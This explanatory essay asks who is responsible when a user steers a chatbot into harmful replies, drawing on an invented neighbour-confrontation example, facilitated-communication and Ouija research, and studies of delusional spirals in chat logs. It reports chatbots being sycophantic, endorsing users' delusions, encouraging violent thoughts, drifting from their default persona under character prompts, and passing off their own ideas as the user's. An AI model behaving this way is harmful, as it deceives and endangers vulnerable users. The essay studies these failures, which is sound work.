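# Who is responsible when a user steers a chatbot into a harmful conversation?

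## What is there to divide when a chatbot conversation turns harmful?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Most conversations with chatbots do no harm. A few end in a harmful output, which here means a reply that is itself dangerous or wrongful, such as encouragement to violence. Some users get such a reply by asking for it outright. In other conversations nobody asks for it, and the exchange arrives there step by step, with the user pushing a little and the model going along. Afterwards people disagree about whose doing it was. The user wrote half of the text. The developer, the company that trains the model, built the system that produced the other half. (Where another company puts the model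 on the market, that company is the deployer.)

### An invented conversation

Later sections will refer back to this fictional example. A man tells a chatbot that his new neighbour's lights are on at three in the morning and that this bothers him. The chatbot offers ordinary explanations, such as shift work or a baby. He writes back that the neighbour also looked up at his window. In the eighth exchange, the chatbot suggests that he keep a log of what he sees. He later pastes the log into the chat, and the chatbot picks out a "pattern" in the times. By the twentieth exchange, he is writing that the neighbour is watching him, and the chatbot treats this as settled. He asks what anyone with self-respect would do. In the thirtieth exchange, the chatbot urges him to go next door that night and confront the neighbour.

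Three kinds of user could have typed the man's messages word for word. The tester has no suspicious neighbour and wants to see how far the chatbot will go. The believer is sincere and doesn't realise he is leading the chatbot; he thinks he gave it some facts and it drew the conclusion. The vulnerable user is fifteen years old, or is an adult in a mental-health crisis.

The example is plausible. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar staged conversation with Qwen 3 32B, a model whose inner workings are open to researchers. The user kept pressing the idea that the model was conscious. The model's early replies were noncommittal, but later, after the user had mentioned worried relatives, it reassured the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

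### Where a reply comes from

A language model does not store a conversation between replies, so the software sends it the earlier messages, including the model's own replies, followed by each new message. *Conversation state*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". OpenAI can store the conversation and resend it automatically, but it still charges customers for the earlier text as input. When the man sends his thirtieth message, the model's input is the whole transcript so far, up to a maximum length.

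*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a study of models that give medical and veterinary advice to caregivers, puts this in a formula. Slightly simplified, it reads:

$$r_t \sim M(\cdot \mid x, H_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $H_{t-1}$ is everything both sides wrote before it, $x$ is the background the model receives at the start, and $r_t$ is the reply. The sign $\sim$ means that the model $M$ gives each possible reply a probability and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same transcript can therefore lead to an alarming reply on one run and a sensible one on the next. Setting the randomness to zero does not fully remove this variation. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 60 of their experimental changes three times each at that setting, and only 43 had the same kind of effect every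 time.

Because $H$ contains the model's own replies, what the chatbot wrote in the eighth exchange helps to produce what it writes in the thirtieth. To measure how much such replies matter, Li and colleagues took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score barely changed, from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1, though one model, DeepSeek V3.2, did clearly worse without its earlier replies. The researchers then changed one reply at a time in 237 conversations where revealing the task piece by piece had produced a worse result than a single complete request. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one such change improved the result, although most of the individual changes made no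 difference.

Those were tasks like coding and arithmetic, so the figures do not apply to a conversation about a neighbour, even if the mechanism does. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also reports contrary evidence from real conversations, in which models often answer about as well without seeing their earlier replies, partly because many follow-up questions contain all the information needed to answer them. The man's later messages probably do not, since they depend on a log and a "pattern" that came up earlier.

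The model also influences the user. Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed, but point out that a real user might have written something else if the earlier replies had been different. The man would have had no log to paste in if the chatbot had not proposed one.

### Steering and disposition

User steering is everything in the user's messages that makes a harmful reply more likely than neutral messages would. It doesn't have to be intentional, so a user who believes what they write steers as much as a tester who sends the same messages.

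Model disposition is how a model tends to respond across a stated range of conversations, given its training and standing instructions. The model first learns to predict text, which, Lu and colleagues explain, enables it to play many different characters. Further training teaches it to play one of them, a helpful and harmless "Assistant". For standing instructions, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a chain of command that starts with OpenAI's own rules, followed by instructions from the companies that build on its models and from users.

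Lu and colleagues conclude that models are held only loosely to their default character. They tracked the internal activity of three open models while other language models played the user. The models stayed near their default character in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of their own nature. This happened even though the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak, that is, deliberately trying to get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In a separate experiment on one of the models, harmful answers were more common the further it had moved from the default, though the correlation was moderate. None of the three was a frontier model, and simulated users may not behave like people.

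A conversation's length matters as well as its subject. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short conversations and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. A model can have a good disposition over five exchanges and a poor one over thirty, so the definition requires a stated range.

Neither steering nor disposition is visible in a single reply. Steering is the difference between how the model responds to this user's messages and how it responds to neutral ones, so measuring it requires a neutral conversation for comparison. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* uses a simulated caregiver who asks the original question and follows up on the advice, with no assigned personality or stated preference about care. Disposition is a pattern across many conversations, and a single reply is only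 one sample from one of them.

The transcript doesn't show how much the man's messages contributed to the harmful reply. Two models could give him the same reply, word for word, even if his messages influenced one far more than the other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that researchers rerun the last step of his conversation 100 times on each model, and each urges a confrontation 40 times. They then have someone discuss the same neighbour in neutral terms over thirty exchanges. Model A now urges a confrontation once in 100 runs, and model B does so 30 times. The man's messages therefore account for nearly all of model A's harmful replies but only about a quarter of model B's.

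Even model A's record does not clear its developer. A third model might have stayed at one in 100 however hard the man pushed, so the readiness to move from one to 40 is also a disposition. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good, is one such disposition. Lu and colleagues tested three real models. When they asked harmful questions plainly, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the answers were harmful. When they added an instruction to play a suitably unscrupulous character, between 65.3% and 88.5% were. They then kept the prompts the same but limited how far the internal activity of two of the models could move from its default, and the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. Changing either the prompts or the model changed how often the answers were harmful, and this overlap is the main obstacle to giving each side a numerical share.

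### Cause, blame and payment

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things here: what caused the output, who is to blame for it, and who must pay for any injury that follows.

The usual starting point for cause is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the result would not have happened without it. The man's suspicions pass the test, because the chatbot would not have urged him to confront his neighbour if the neighbour had never come up. The chatbot's talk of a pattern may well pass too. A result can have any number of but-for causes.

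Being to blame for a harm requires more than causing it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an essay on criminal law, describes a guest who knocks over a valuable vase because a running child shoves him into it. The guest helped cause the breakage but is not to blame, because he had no control. He would also not be to blame if he broke the vase by opening a door into it and had no reason to expect a vase there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts of blame share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of what might follow, and freedom to act otherwise.

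These conditions distinguish the three users, even though each contributes equally to the thirtieth reply. The model receives the same words from each. The tester knew what he was doing and chose it. If he only wanted to test the chatbot, he may have done nothing wrong, but he can hardly complain that it misled him. The believer chose his words without knowing where they were leading the chatbot, and whether he should have known is a hard question. As for the vulnerable user, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we attribute autonomy in degrees, less to a child than to an adult, and that mental illness can reduce it further.

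The developer's blame may also vary with the user, depending on what it knew or should have expected about its users. But a model cannot respond differently to three people whose messages and account details are identical. The developer has to choose one way for the model to respond to all of them, and a reply that amuses the tester may also reach a frightened teenager. In May 2026 OpenAI announced updates meant to identify risk from "subtle or evolving cues" (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*). These updates can help only when the model receives such cues.

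Payment is a separate matter, and it comes up only if somebody is injured. If the man goes next door and he or his neighbour is hurt in a scuffle, his own decision to go stands between the output and the injury. A person can owe damages without being to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* contrasts driving, where the duty is not to injure others carelessly, with blasting with dynamite, where the duty is not to injure them at all, so a blaster who took every precaution still owes for the damage. The injured person's conduct can also count. California's general rule, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on himself or herself.

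### Why the developer stands in for the model

A model can be a cause of harm in its own right, as a worn brake can be a cause of a crash, but blame and payment need somebody who can answer and pay. Most philosophers, according to *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, deny that present computers can be morally responsible. Some argue that a machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer, others that engineered capacities do not amount to the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed treating artificial agents as accountable, though not responsible, so that people could deal with a misbehaving one directly by modifying or deleting it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objected that this draws attention away from the people who build and deploy such systems. Her objection seems right for the neighbour case, because modifying the chatbot might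 protect the next user but would compensate nobody, and the developer would have to do the modifying anyway.

The law has moved the same way. Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it "autonomously caused the harm". Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes an earlier Canadian tribunal ruling that called the idea that a chatbot is a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission".

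Having to answer for the model does not make the developer guilty. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes answerability from liability. A driver who has hit your parked car owes you an explanation, and a good enough one, such as a child in the road, clears him of blame. In the same way, the developer has to explain the thirtieth reply before anyone can say whether the developer did wrong. A developer is also made up of many people, and computer failures often involve what philosophers call the problem of many hands. In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients, three of whom died. Investigators traced the accidents to software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and overconfidence, but found no one person to blame. Treating the company as a single party leaves it to divide responsibility among its own people.

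### Two simple answers

One common answer is "the user made it say that". Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) gives an early legal version, using the example of a terrorist group that turns a model into a recruiting tool. It suggests that the model's creator could argue that the group's elaborate prompting bypassed the safeguards and so broke the causal link. This argument fits the tester fairly well but the believer badly, because it assumes that users who push a chatbot know they are pushing it. It also ignores everything the chatbot added to the transcript, including the log and the "pattern", and the possibility that another model would have held steady under the same thirty messages.

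The opposite answer is that the company is responsible because its product said it. A Munich court took roughly this line in May 2026 when it held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates for search queries. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court saw an overview as composing new assertions, where an ordinary search engine only lists links. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal. The wronged party in that case was a publisher that Google's summary had linked to scams, and the case did not depend on a user who had spent an evening drawing out the falsehood. The man in the example supplied the suspicion and kept returning to it, and he may also be the one who gets hurt. An answer based only on what the product said ignores his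 role and the possible harm to him. It also gives the same verdict for the tester and the fifteen-year-old, and for model A and model B.

Both answers depend on the man being able to reread the transcript and identify which ideas were his. But if asked the next morning, he would probably say that the chatbot thought of the idea first.

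## Can people write the other side's words without knowing it?

If the man credited the chatbot with his own idea, he would be making a well-documented kind of mistake. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have studied people who sincerely attribute their own words or movements to someone else. Almost none of this research involved chatbots, so applying it to them is an inference, which is stronger in some cases than in others.

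### From the pendulum to the keyboard

By 1852 physiologists accepted that the body can move without a decision to move, as when a loud noise makes a person flinch. In *On the influence of Suggestion in Modifying and directing Muscular Movement*, a lecture at the Royal Institution in London, William Carpenter (1852) argued that an idea alone can have the same effect. He used this "ideo-motor" principle to explain the divining rod and the weight that swings from a person's finger with no apparent effort. The person expects a certain result and thinks of nothing else, and their muscles produce it without their willing it. The term "ideomotor action" still refers to movement that people produce from an expectation without feeling that they are producing it.

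The pendulum remains the easiest demonstration. Wegner and Wheatley (1999) write in *Apparent Mental Causation* that a weight on a chain usually swings the way its holder expects, especially when the holder is trying to prevent it. They attribute the illusion to the device's awkwardness. The weight moves in the opposite direction to the hand, and a badly timed attempt to stop it can start it again, so the holder loses track of the link between what he intends and what he sees. They put table-turning, in which people rest their hands on a table and it seems to move by itself, in the same category. Another example is the Ouija board, where two or more players put their fingers on a pointer that slides over a printed alphabet and spells out answers.

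Facilitated communication, devised by the teacher Rosemary Crossley, produced much longer texts. A helper holds the hand or arm of a person with autism or another disability that impairs speech, and steadies it over a keyboard. Trainers warn the helper not to influence the typing. People who had never spoken appeared to write sentences and even lengthy reports this way. Hundreds of helpers had the strong impression that the words came from the other person. In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow thought it unlikely that so many were lying.

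### The blind test

When the helper and the client both know the answer to a question, nobody can tell which of them typed it. In the test that settled who was typing, they therefore know different things.

The tester first shows the client and the helper the same picture, and the pair types its name. A correct word shows only that the pair can type. The tester then arranges a screen so that the client sees a cup while the helper sees a bus, and the pair types again. "Cup" must have come from the client and "bus" from the helper. Showing the helper a different picture is better than showing the helper nothing, because a helper who saw nothing might produce a nonsense word, and so might a nervous client.

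Wheeler and three colleagues published such a test in 1993. As Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, describe it, the pairs named the client's picture correctly only when the helper had seen the same one. (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow describe the study differently, with questions played through separate headphones, but report the same outcome: the answers fitted what the helper had received.)

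Saloviita and colleagues tested all 11 children who regularly used the method at two schools in a Finnish city. The method's defenders had objected that formal tests make clients anxious and that some clients have trouble finding an exact word, so the researchers had the school's speech therapist run the sessions and accepted approximate answers. The pairs answered correctly in 81 of 100 attempts when the helper knew the answer, but were right or partly right in 3 of 190 when the helper did not.

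Many of the wrong answers could be traced to the helper. In one task, the child and the helper read different words, and the helper's word appeared in 35 of 72 answers. In another, the child saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit while the helper saw only the word "sleeps". No answer mentioned a rabbit, but several described a girl sleeping, and one pair typed, in Finnish, "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". The helper had apparently made up a scene from that one word. One boy could write his name with a pen, but when his helper's eyes were closed, the pair typed five letters, none of them in his name.

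Such sincere mistakes can do great harm. ScienceNordic's *Ouija board study highlights ineffective treatment for autism* recounts the case of Janyce Boynton, who in 1992 was helping an autistic student named Betsy to type. The messages accused Betsy's parents of abuse. The authorities took Betsy and her brother from their home and charged the parents. Before the trial, examiners showed Betsy and Boynton different pictures, and the pair never typed what Betsy had seen. An examiner then showed Betsy a key while Boynton was out of the room. The pair could not name it until Boynton had seen it too, and then they answered quickly. Boynton accepted that she had written the accusations herself, and the charges were dropped. Twenty years later she urged other helpers to have themselves tested.

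Boynton's case bears on whether the believer in the neighbour example should have known that he was leading the chatbot. Helpers can arrange a blind test, and by the mid-1990s the published results gave them good reason to, but a man typing alone has no such test and may never have heard that he needs one.

### Producing the words and crediting them

A person needs very little training to make the helpers' mistake. Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues (1998), in *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, taught the method to 40 college students with a commercial training video. Each student then helped a woman whom the experimenters described as developmentally disabled and unable to speak. She was secretly working for them. The students had received information that was mostly unknown to her, and 89% of them produced answers that matched it. All 40 credited her with at least part of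 the typing, and most with all of it. Telling students about the controversy over the method made no difference. Their responses also correlated with how they did on a simple pendulum test, which supports the ideomotor explanation.

In five experiments using yes-or-no questions, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow separately measured two things that happen in such a session. The helper produces an answer and credits it to somebody else.

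| Experiment | Students | Task | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Influence credited to partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Answer at random | 82% | 54% | No partner |
| 2 | 60 | Answer at random, some for a prize | 65% | 54% | No partner |
| 3 | 19 | Sense the partner's finger movements | 87% | 60% | 36% |
| 4 | 66 | The same, after a film for or against the method | 82% | 51% | 32% |
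| 5 | 70 | Sense finger movements, or only empathise | 93% | 55% | 43% touching, 32% not touching |

In the first two experiments, random answers would have been right about half the time, but students who heard "Does a triangle have 3 sides?" could not keep their knowledge out of their answers. A chance to win $50 for the most random answers did not help and only made students think they had succeeded. Those with the incentive guessed that 52% of their answers were correct, but 64% were.

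In the other three experiments, the partner was a confederate who heard no questions through the headphones. In experiment 3, the confederate's fingers lay on top of the student's, and the student tried to feel which key the confederate wanted to press. The confederate's true influence was therefore zero, but every student estimated it to be higher.

Experiment 4 varied what the students believed about facilitated communication. Those who had watched a film praising it credited the partner with 41% of the influence, compared with 24% for those who had watched a film debunking it. The first group was also more likely to report feeling a pulse from the partner's finger. The films had no effect on how many questions the students got right. In experiment 5, students who did not touch the partner at all still credited the partner with about a third of the influence.

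In all three experiments, the number of easy questions that students got right was almost unrelated to how much credit they gave the partner. Wegner and colleagues concluded that producing an answer and crediting it to someone else are separate processes. If the same is true of chatbot users, the man's memory of who thought of the idea is poor evidence of how much his messages contributed. But the experiments were milder than real life. The students only pressed "yes" or "no", and on average they kept more than half of the credit for themselves.

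Wegner and colleagues object to explaining facilitated communication by ideomotor action, because ideomotor effects "tend to be small" and seldom account for long actions with many stages, such as typing a report. They propose instead that helpers produce the text as they would any other voluntary act and lose only the sense of having done it. On this account, a long message is a series of small decisions. Some helpers say they guess a client's word and type its first letters to get the client started, or finish a word once they have the gist.

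An essay on a website critical of the method, *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, discusses the objection and adds that helpers also give cues through posture, nods and tone of voice. It describes a 1997 study in which Emiko Kezuka measured the pressure between helper and client. The helper tensed when the client's finger moved away from the right letter and relaxed when it was over it. With practice, the client learned to press when the helper relaxed. The clients in that study were therefore responding to the helper's cues, even though the message was not theirs.

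The objection is mostly irrelevant to chatbots. A user types whole sentences on purpose, so ideomotor action in the strict sense plays no part. If there is a resemblance, it is that the user may credit the chatbot with something he contributed himself. He knows what he typed but may not realise how much it affected the reply.

### When an act feels like one's own

Wegner and Wheatley proposed three conditions for feeling that one has done something. The thought of the act must come shortly before it (priority), the thought must match what happens (consistency), and there must be no other apparent cause (exclusivity). On this view, the feeling of having acted is a conclusion drawn from clues, so people can mistakenly disown something they did or claim something they did not do.

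In their experiment, people falsely claimed to have intended an action. Each of 51 students sat opposite a confederate of the experimenters. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 toys, stopping every 30 seconds or so. After each stop, the student rated how much he or she had intended it, from 0 to 100%. The student also heard words through headphones, some of them names of toys in the picture. Four times, the confederate forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy. The student heard that toy named 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

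On average, students rated the forced stops as 52% intended, slightly less than the 56% for stops they made freely. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than at the other two timings, as the priority condition predicts. But the evidence is limited because the confederate often failed to force the stop. Each timing has usable results from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had usable results for all four.

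Ouija players make the opposite mistake outside the laboratory. In *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions*, Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues (2018) recruited 40 volunteers in pairs at a Ouija conference and fitted them with eye trackers. Each pair spelled "BALTIMORE" on purpose and also held an ordinary session, asking the board whatever they liked. The researchers counted players as predicting a letter if they looked at it before the pointer arrived. Players were 37.9% less likely to predict each letter in the ordinary session than when spelling on purpose. Some of the board's answers were gibberish, but even for the meaningful ones, players were 21.3% less likely to predict each letter.

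Even so, someone was steering the answers. The researchers counted a letter as predicted if either player had looked at it in time. By that measure, pairs in an ordinary session predicted meaningful answers about as well as single players did when spelling on purpose. This is partly because two people have two chances to look at the right letter, but prediction also improved by roughly five percentage points with each letter of a meaningful answer. The researchers suggest that the first letters come up more or less by chance, and that the players then see fewer and fewer possible words and complete one together without realising it.

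Players who believed that the board can reach spirits tended to say that the pointer had moved by itself. Those who thought the players' subconscious minds moved it tended to say that the other player had pushed it, and admitted to less pushing of their own. Both groups seem to have underestimated their own part. ScienceNordic describes a more direct demonstration in which a blindfolded player moved the pointer and afterwards said that the other player, who had not been touching it, had moved it.

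Wegner and Wheatley did not write about chatbots, but their three conditions are easy to apply to a user reading a reply. Priority is weak because the man voiced his first suspicion many exchanges before the chatbot told him to go next door, and they estimate that a thought must come within three to 30 seconds of an act to feel like its cause. Consistency is weak because he typed complaints about lights and glances and got back an orderly account of a "pattern" in wording that was not his. Like the person holding the pendulum, he cannot easily trace the result back to what he did.

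Exclusivity fails most clearly, because the chatbot appears on screen as a second author. People readily accept this author as real. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which users read more understanding into a program than its workings justify. The paper compares this to seeing faces in random shapes, since coherent, responsive language gives the impression of a mind behind the words. In experiment 4 of *Clever Hands*, a stronger belief that their partner could be answering was enough to make students give the partner more credit.

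The theory does not directly cover this case, because it concerns a person's own acts and the man is right that he did not write the reply. But he may overlook how much his messages shaped it. Wegner and colleagues list four ways people describe their part in a joint action so that it disappears: they were doing nothing, only getting the other started, reacting, or collaborating. The man could sincerely say any of these about his thirty messages.

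### A partner that adds something

The Ouija board comparison works best where the user supplies the content. The lights, the glance at the window and the belief that the neighbour was watching all came from the man. When the chatbot later treats it as fact that the neighbour was watching, he takes this as a second opinion, but the chatbot's only evidence is what he told it.

The comparison fails where the chatbot supplies something itself. Unlike a pointer, which adds nothing to the message, a trained model adds a great deal. When testers kept the answer from the helper in facilitated communication, correct answers nearly vanished. If a tester keeps the man's suspicions out of the conversation, a chatbot can still write fluent paragraphs about neighbours, and a badly trained one may still urge a confrontation, as the invented model B did. The chatbot also contributed the log and the "pattern",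 though it built them on the man's material.

Taniguchi, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *CoCre-Sam*, give a mathematical account of what can happen when both partners contribute. They accept that ideomotor action explains why a Ouija pointer moves, but not how it comes to spell sensible words. In their model, each player has a private sense of which letter should come next and nudges the pointer accordingly, with some random jitter. For two players with equal jitter, the chance that the pair picks letter $c$ is approximately

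$$P(c) \propto \sqrt{P_1(c)\,P_2(c)}$$

Here $P_1(c)$ and $P_2(c)$ are the chances that each player, acting alone, would pick the letter $c$, and $\propto$ means the results are scaled to add up to one. Suppose one player gives the letters A, B and C chances of 60%, 35% and 5%, and the other gives them 5%, 35% and 60%. Together they pick B about half the time and A and C about a quarter of the time each, so the most likely letter is one that was neither player's first choice.

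The researchers tested the model on simulated players trained on flower names. One player leaned towards colourful flowers and favoured "petunia", while the other leaned towards duller ones and favoured "quassia". Together they often produced "quaker" and "jacobinia". The proof requires both players to push the same pointer at the same time, whereas a user and a chatbot take turns, so the formula cannot be used to divide a chat between them. But a chat could also end somewhere neither side would likely have reached alone, and then there may be no single answer to whose idea it was.

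Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in 1904, may be a better comparison than a pointer. Hans seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Investigators found that von Osten leaned forward when someone asked a question and straightened up when Hans had tapped the right number of times, which signaled the horse to stop. Von Osten denied influencing Hans even after they explained this to him. Hans knew none of the answers, but he had become very good at responding to people's unintended cues. A sycophantic chatbot also responds to such cues, although it has a great deal of knowledge as well. It also matters for responsibility that von Osten both trained Hans and gave the cues, whereas a developer trains the chatbot and the user gives the cues.

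Users can also make the opposite mistake and take credit for the chatbot's work. In *Dead Cognitions*, Tuor (2026) calls one cause of this "attribution laundering": a model does most of the thinking and then presents the result as the user's insight, with phrases such as "as you noted". Tuor argues that this is dangerous because people are less critical of conclusions they believe they reached themselves. The essay reports no experiment, but its own writing is a small illustration. Tuor wrote it with Anthropic's model Claude and had the text coloured to show each contribution. By that count, 28% was his. He had to correct the colouring because Claude had marked one of his ideas as its own and some of its own work as his. Even then, he was unsure how to separate their contributions.

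The man might therefore mistake the chatbot's idea for his own if it introduced the "pattern" with "as you noticed". He might also attribute his own suspicion to the chatbot if it presented that suspicion as something it had found.

### What users expect of a chatbot

People's expectations can change how they judge a program without changing the program itself. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites an experiment by Denisova and Cairns in which players had a better experience of a game when they expected its AI to adapt to them, even though it didn't. This is a placebo effect and doesn't involve steering.

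With a chatbot, a user's expectation can also shape their messages, and so the replies. A 2023 experiment suggests that this happens. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports that researchers at the MIT Media Lab asked 300 people to try a program as a source of mental health support. They told one group that it had no motives, another that its makers had trained it to show empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. Everything else about the program was the same for all three groups. After 10 to 30 minutes with it, most people in each group described an experience that matched what the researchers had told them.

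Half of the participants talked to GPT-3, a language model, and the other half to ELIZA, which answers by fixed rules. The effect appeared only with GPT-3. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, describes a feedback loop in which people who expected a caring program were more positive towards it, and it became more positive in return, while the reverse happened with people who expected manipulation. The ELIZA result supports him, because a pure placebo effect should have appeared with both programs, but ELIZA's replies may have been too crude to sustain any expectation. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strong the loop is in current chatbots.

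This study is still the most direct evidence of unwitting steering described here, because the participants had only been asked to try the program and say how well it worked. However, it shows only a change in tone, not that a user's beliefs can bring out a harmful reply. To test that, researchers need conversations that went wrong. Unlike a Ouija session, a saved chat transcript records which side first put each idea into words.

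## In real delusional conversations, who leads whom?

Researchers can use chat logs to look for where a false belief entered a conversation and how each side responded to it. The most detailed evidence comes from delusional spirals, long conversations in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

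### Nineteen people's logs

Some of the 19 answered a survey the researchers had advertised, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel chatbots have harmed them. When the chatbot could be identified from the logs, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. The researchers dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion, so we can learn from their sample what happens during a spiral, but not how common spirals are or why most conversations with the same chatbots never become one.

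After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for things a message might do, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. To check the results, three researchers independently labelled each of 560 messages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement among the researchers was 0.61, and agreement between Gemini and their majority was 0.57. Most of Gemini's errors were extra labels. The majority rejected 116 of the 299 labels Gemini gave, while Gemini missed only 8 of the 191 that the majority gave. Half of the test messages were ones Gemini had already marked, so these proportions do not apply to the full logs, but the tendency to over-label probably does.

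Several codes have a version for each side. The table gives the average rate across participants.

| What the message does | Users' messages | Chatbots' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 29.4% |
| Treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 21.2% |
| Takes up themes such as "awakening" | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| Expresses friendship | 21.6% | 10.8% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9.1% |

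Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. Users voiced thoughts of violence against others in 82 messages. In the paper's chart, chatbots encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in a sixth, though the text gives 17% for encouragement in one place. Only two of the 19 users voiced such thoughts in five or more messages, so these figures are weak evidence about chatbots in general.

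The researchers' summaries of the logs suggest that the false idea sometimes came from the chatbot and sometimes from the user. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly. Another asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot supplied a new "physics framework" that they then developed together. But one user gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness, and another had it write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another. Another user brought in articles as evidence against the chatbot's sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them.

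Chatbots wrote 59,822 messages endorsing a delusion and users wrote 27,677, but these counts do not show who was leading, because a chatbot that only agreed with its user at length could produce the same imbalance. Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages. This does not establish that users led, because a conversation that is already romantic will contain more declarations of love from both sides, whoever started it. To separate the two sides' influence, researchers have to account for each side's tendency to continue what it was already doing.

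### Four pathways

In psychiatry, a *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Technological folie à deux* that something similar happens with chatbots. In their account, the user voices a mistaken belief and the chatbot validates it. Because the validation seems to come from someone knowledgeable and objective, the user grows more confident and gives the chatbot more to agree with.

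Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this account on 390,447 messages, also from 19 people and labelled in the same way. They used only one fact about each message, whether it endorsed a delusion, and estimated how strongly earlier delusional messages predicted later ones along four pathways:

- from user to chatbot, which they call belief mirroring
- from chatbot to user, or belief reinforcement
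- from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, or belief entrenchment
- from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones, or self-consistency maintenance

Each pathway has a running total, $z$, which stands for the influence that has built up along it. The total jumps when a delusional message arrives and fades each time the influenced side takes a turn:

$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}\,(z_{t-1} + u_t)$$

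Here $u_t$ is the number of new delusional messages on that pathway since the last turn, and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. The half-life, the number of turns it takes for the influence to halve, is $\ln 2/\lambda$. All totals reset to zero when a new conversation begins.

The totals then help to predict the next message. With $H$ for the human and $C$ for the chatbot, and the source of the influence written first, the equations are

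$$\text{log-odds(user's message is delusional)} = \alpha_H + \beta_{CH}\,z_{CH} + \beta_{HH}\,z_{HH}$$

$$\text{log-odds(chatbot's message is delusional)} = \alpha_C + \beta_{HC}\,z_{HC} + \beta_{CC}\,z_{CC}$$

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The $\alpha$ terms are baselines and each coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of a pathway; both vary from person to person. The estimates below are averages over participants, except in the last column, which gives the average influence over all messages in the logs.

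| Pathway | Coefficient $\beta$ | Decay $\lambda$ | Half-life (turns) | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on himself or herself | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The coefficients make the user look more than four times as influential as the chatbot, but the averages put the chatbot ahead.

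### One message at a time

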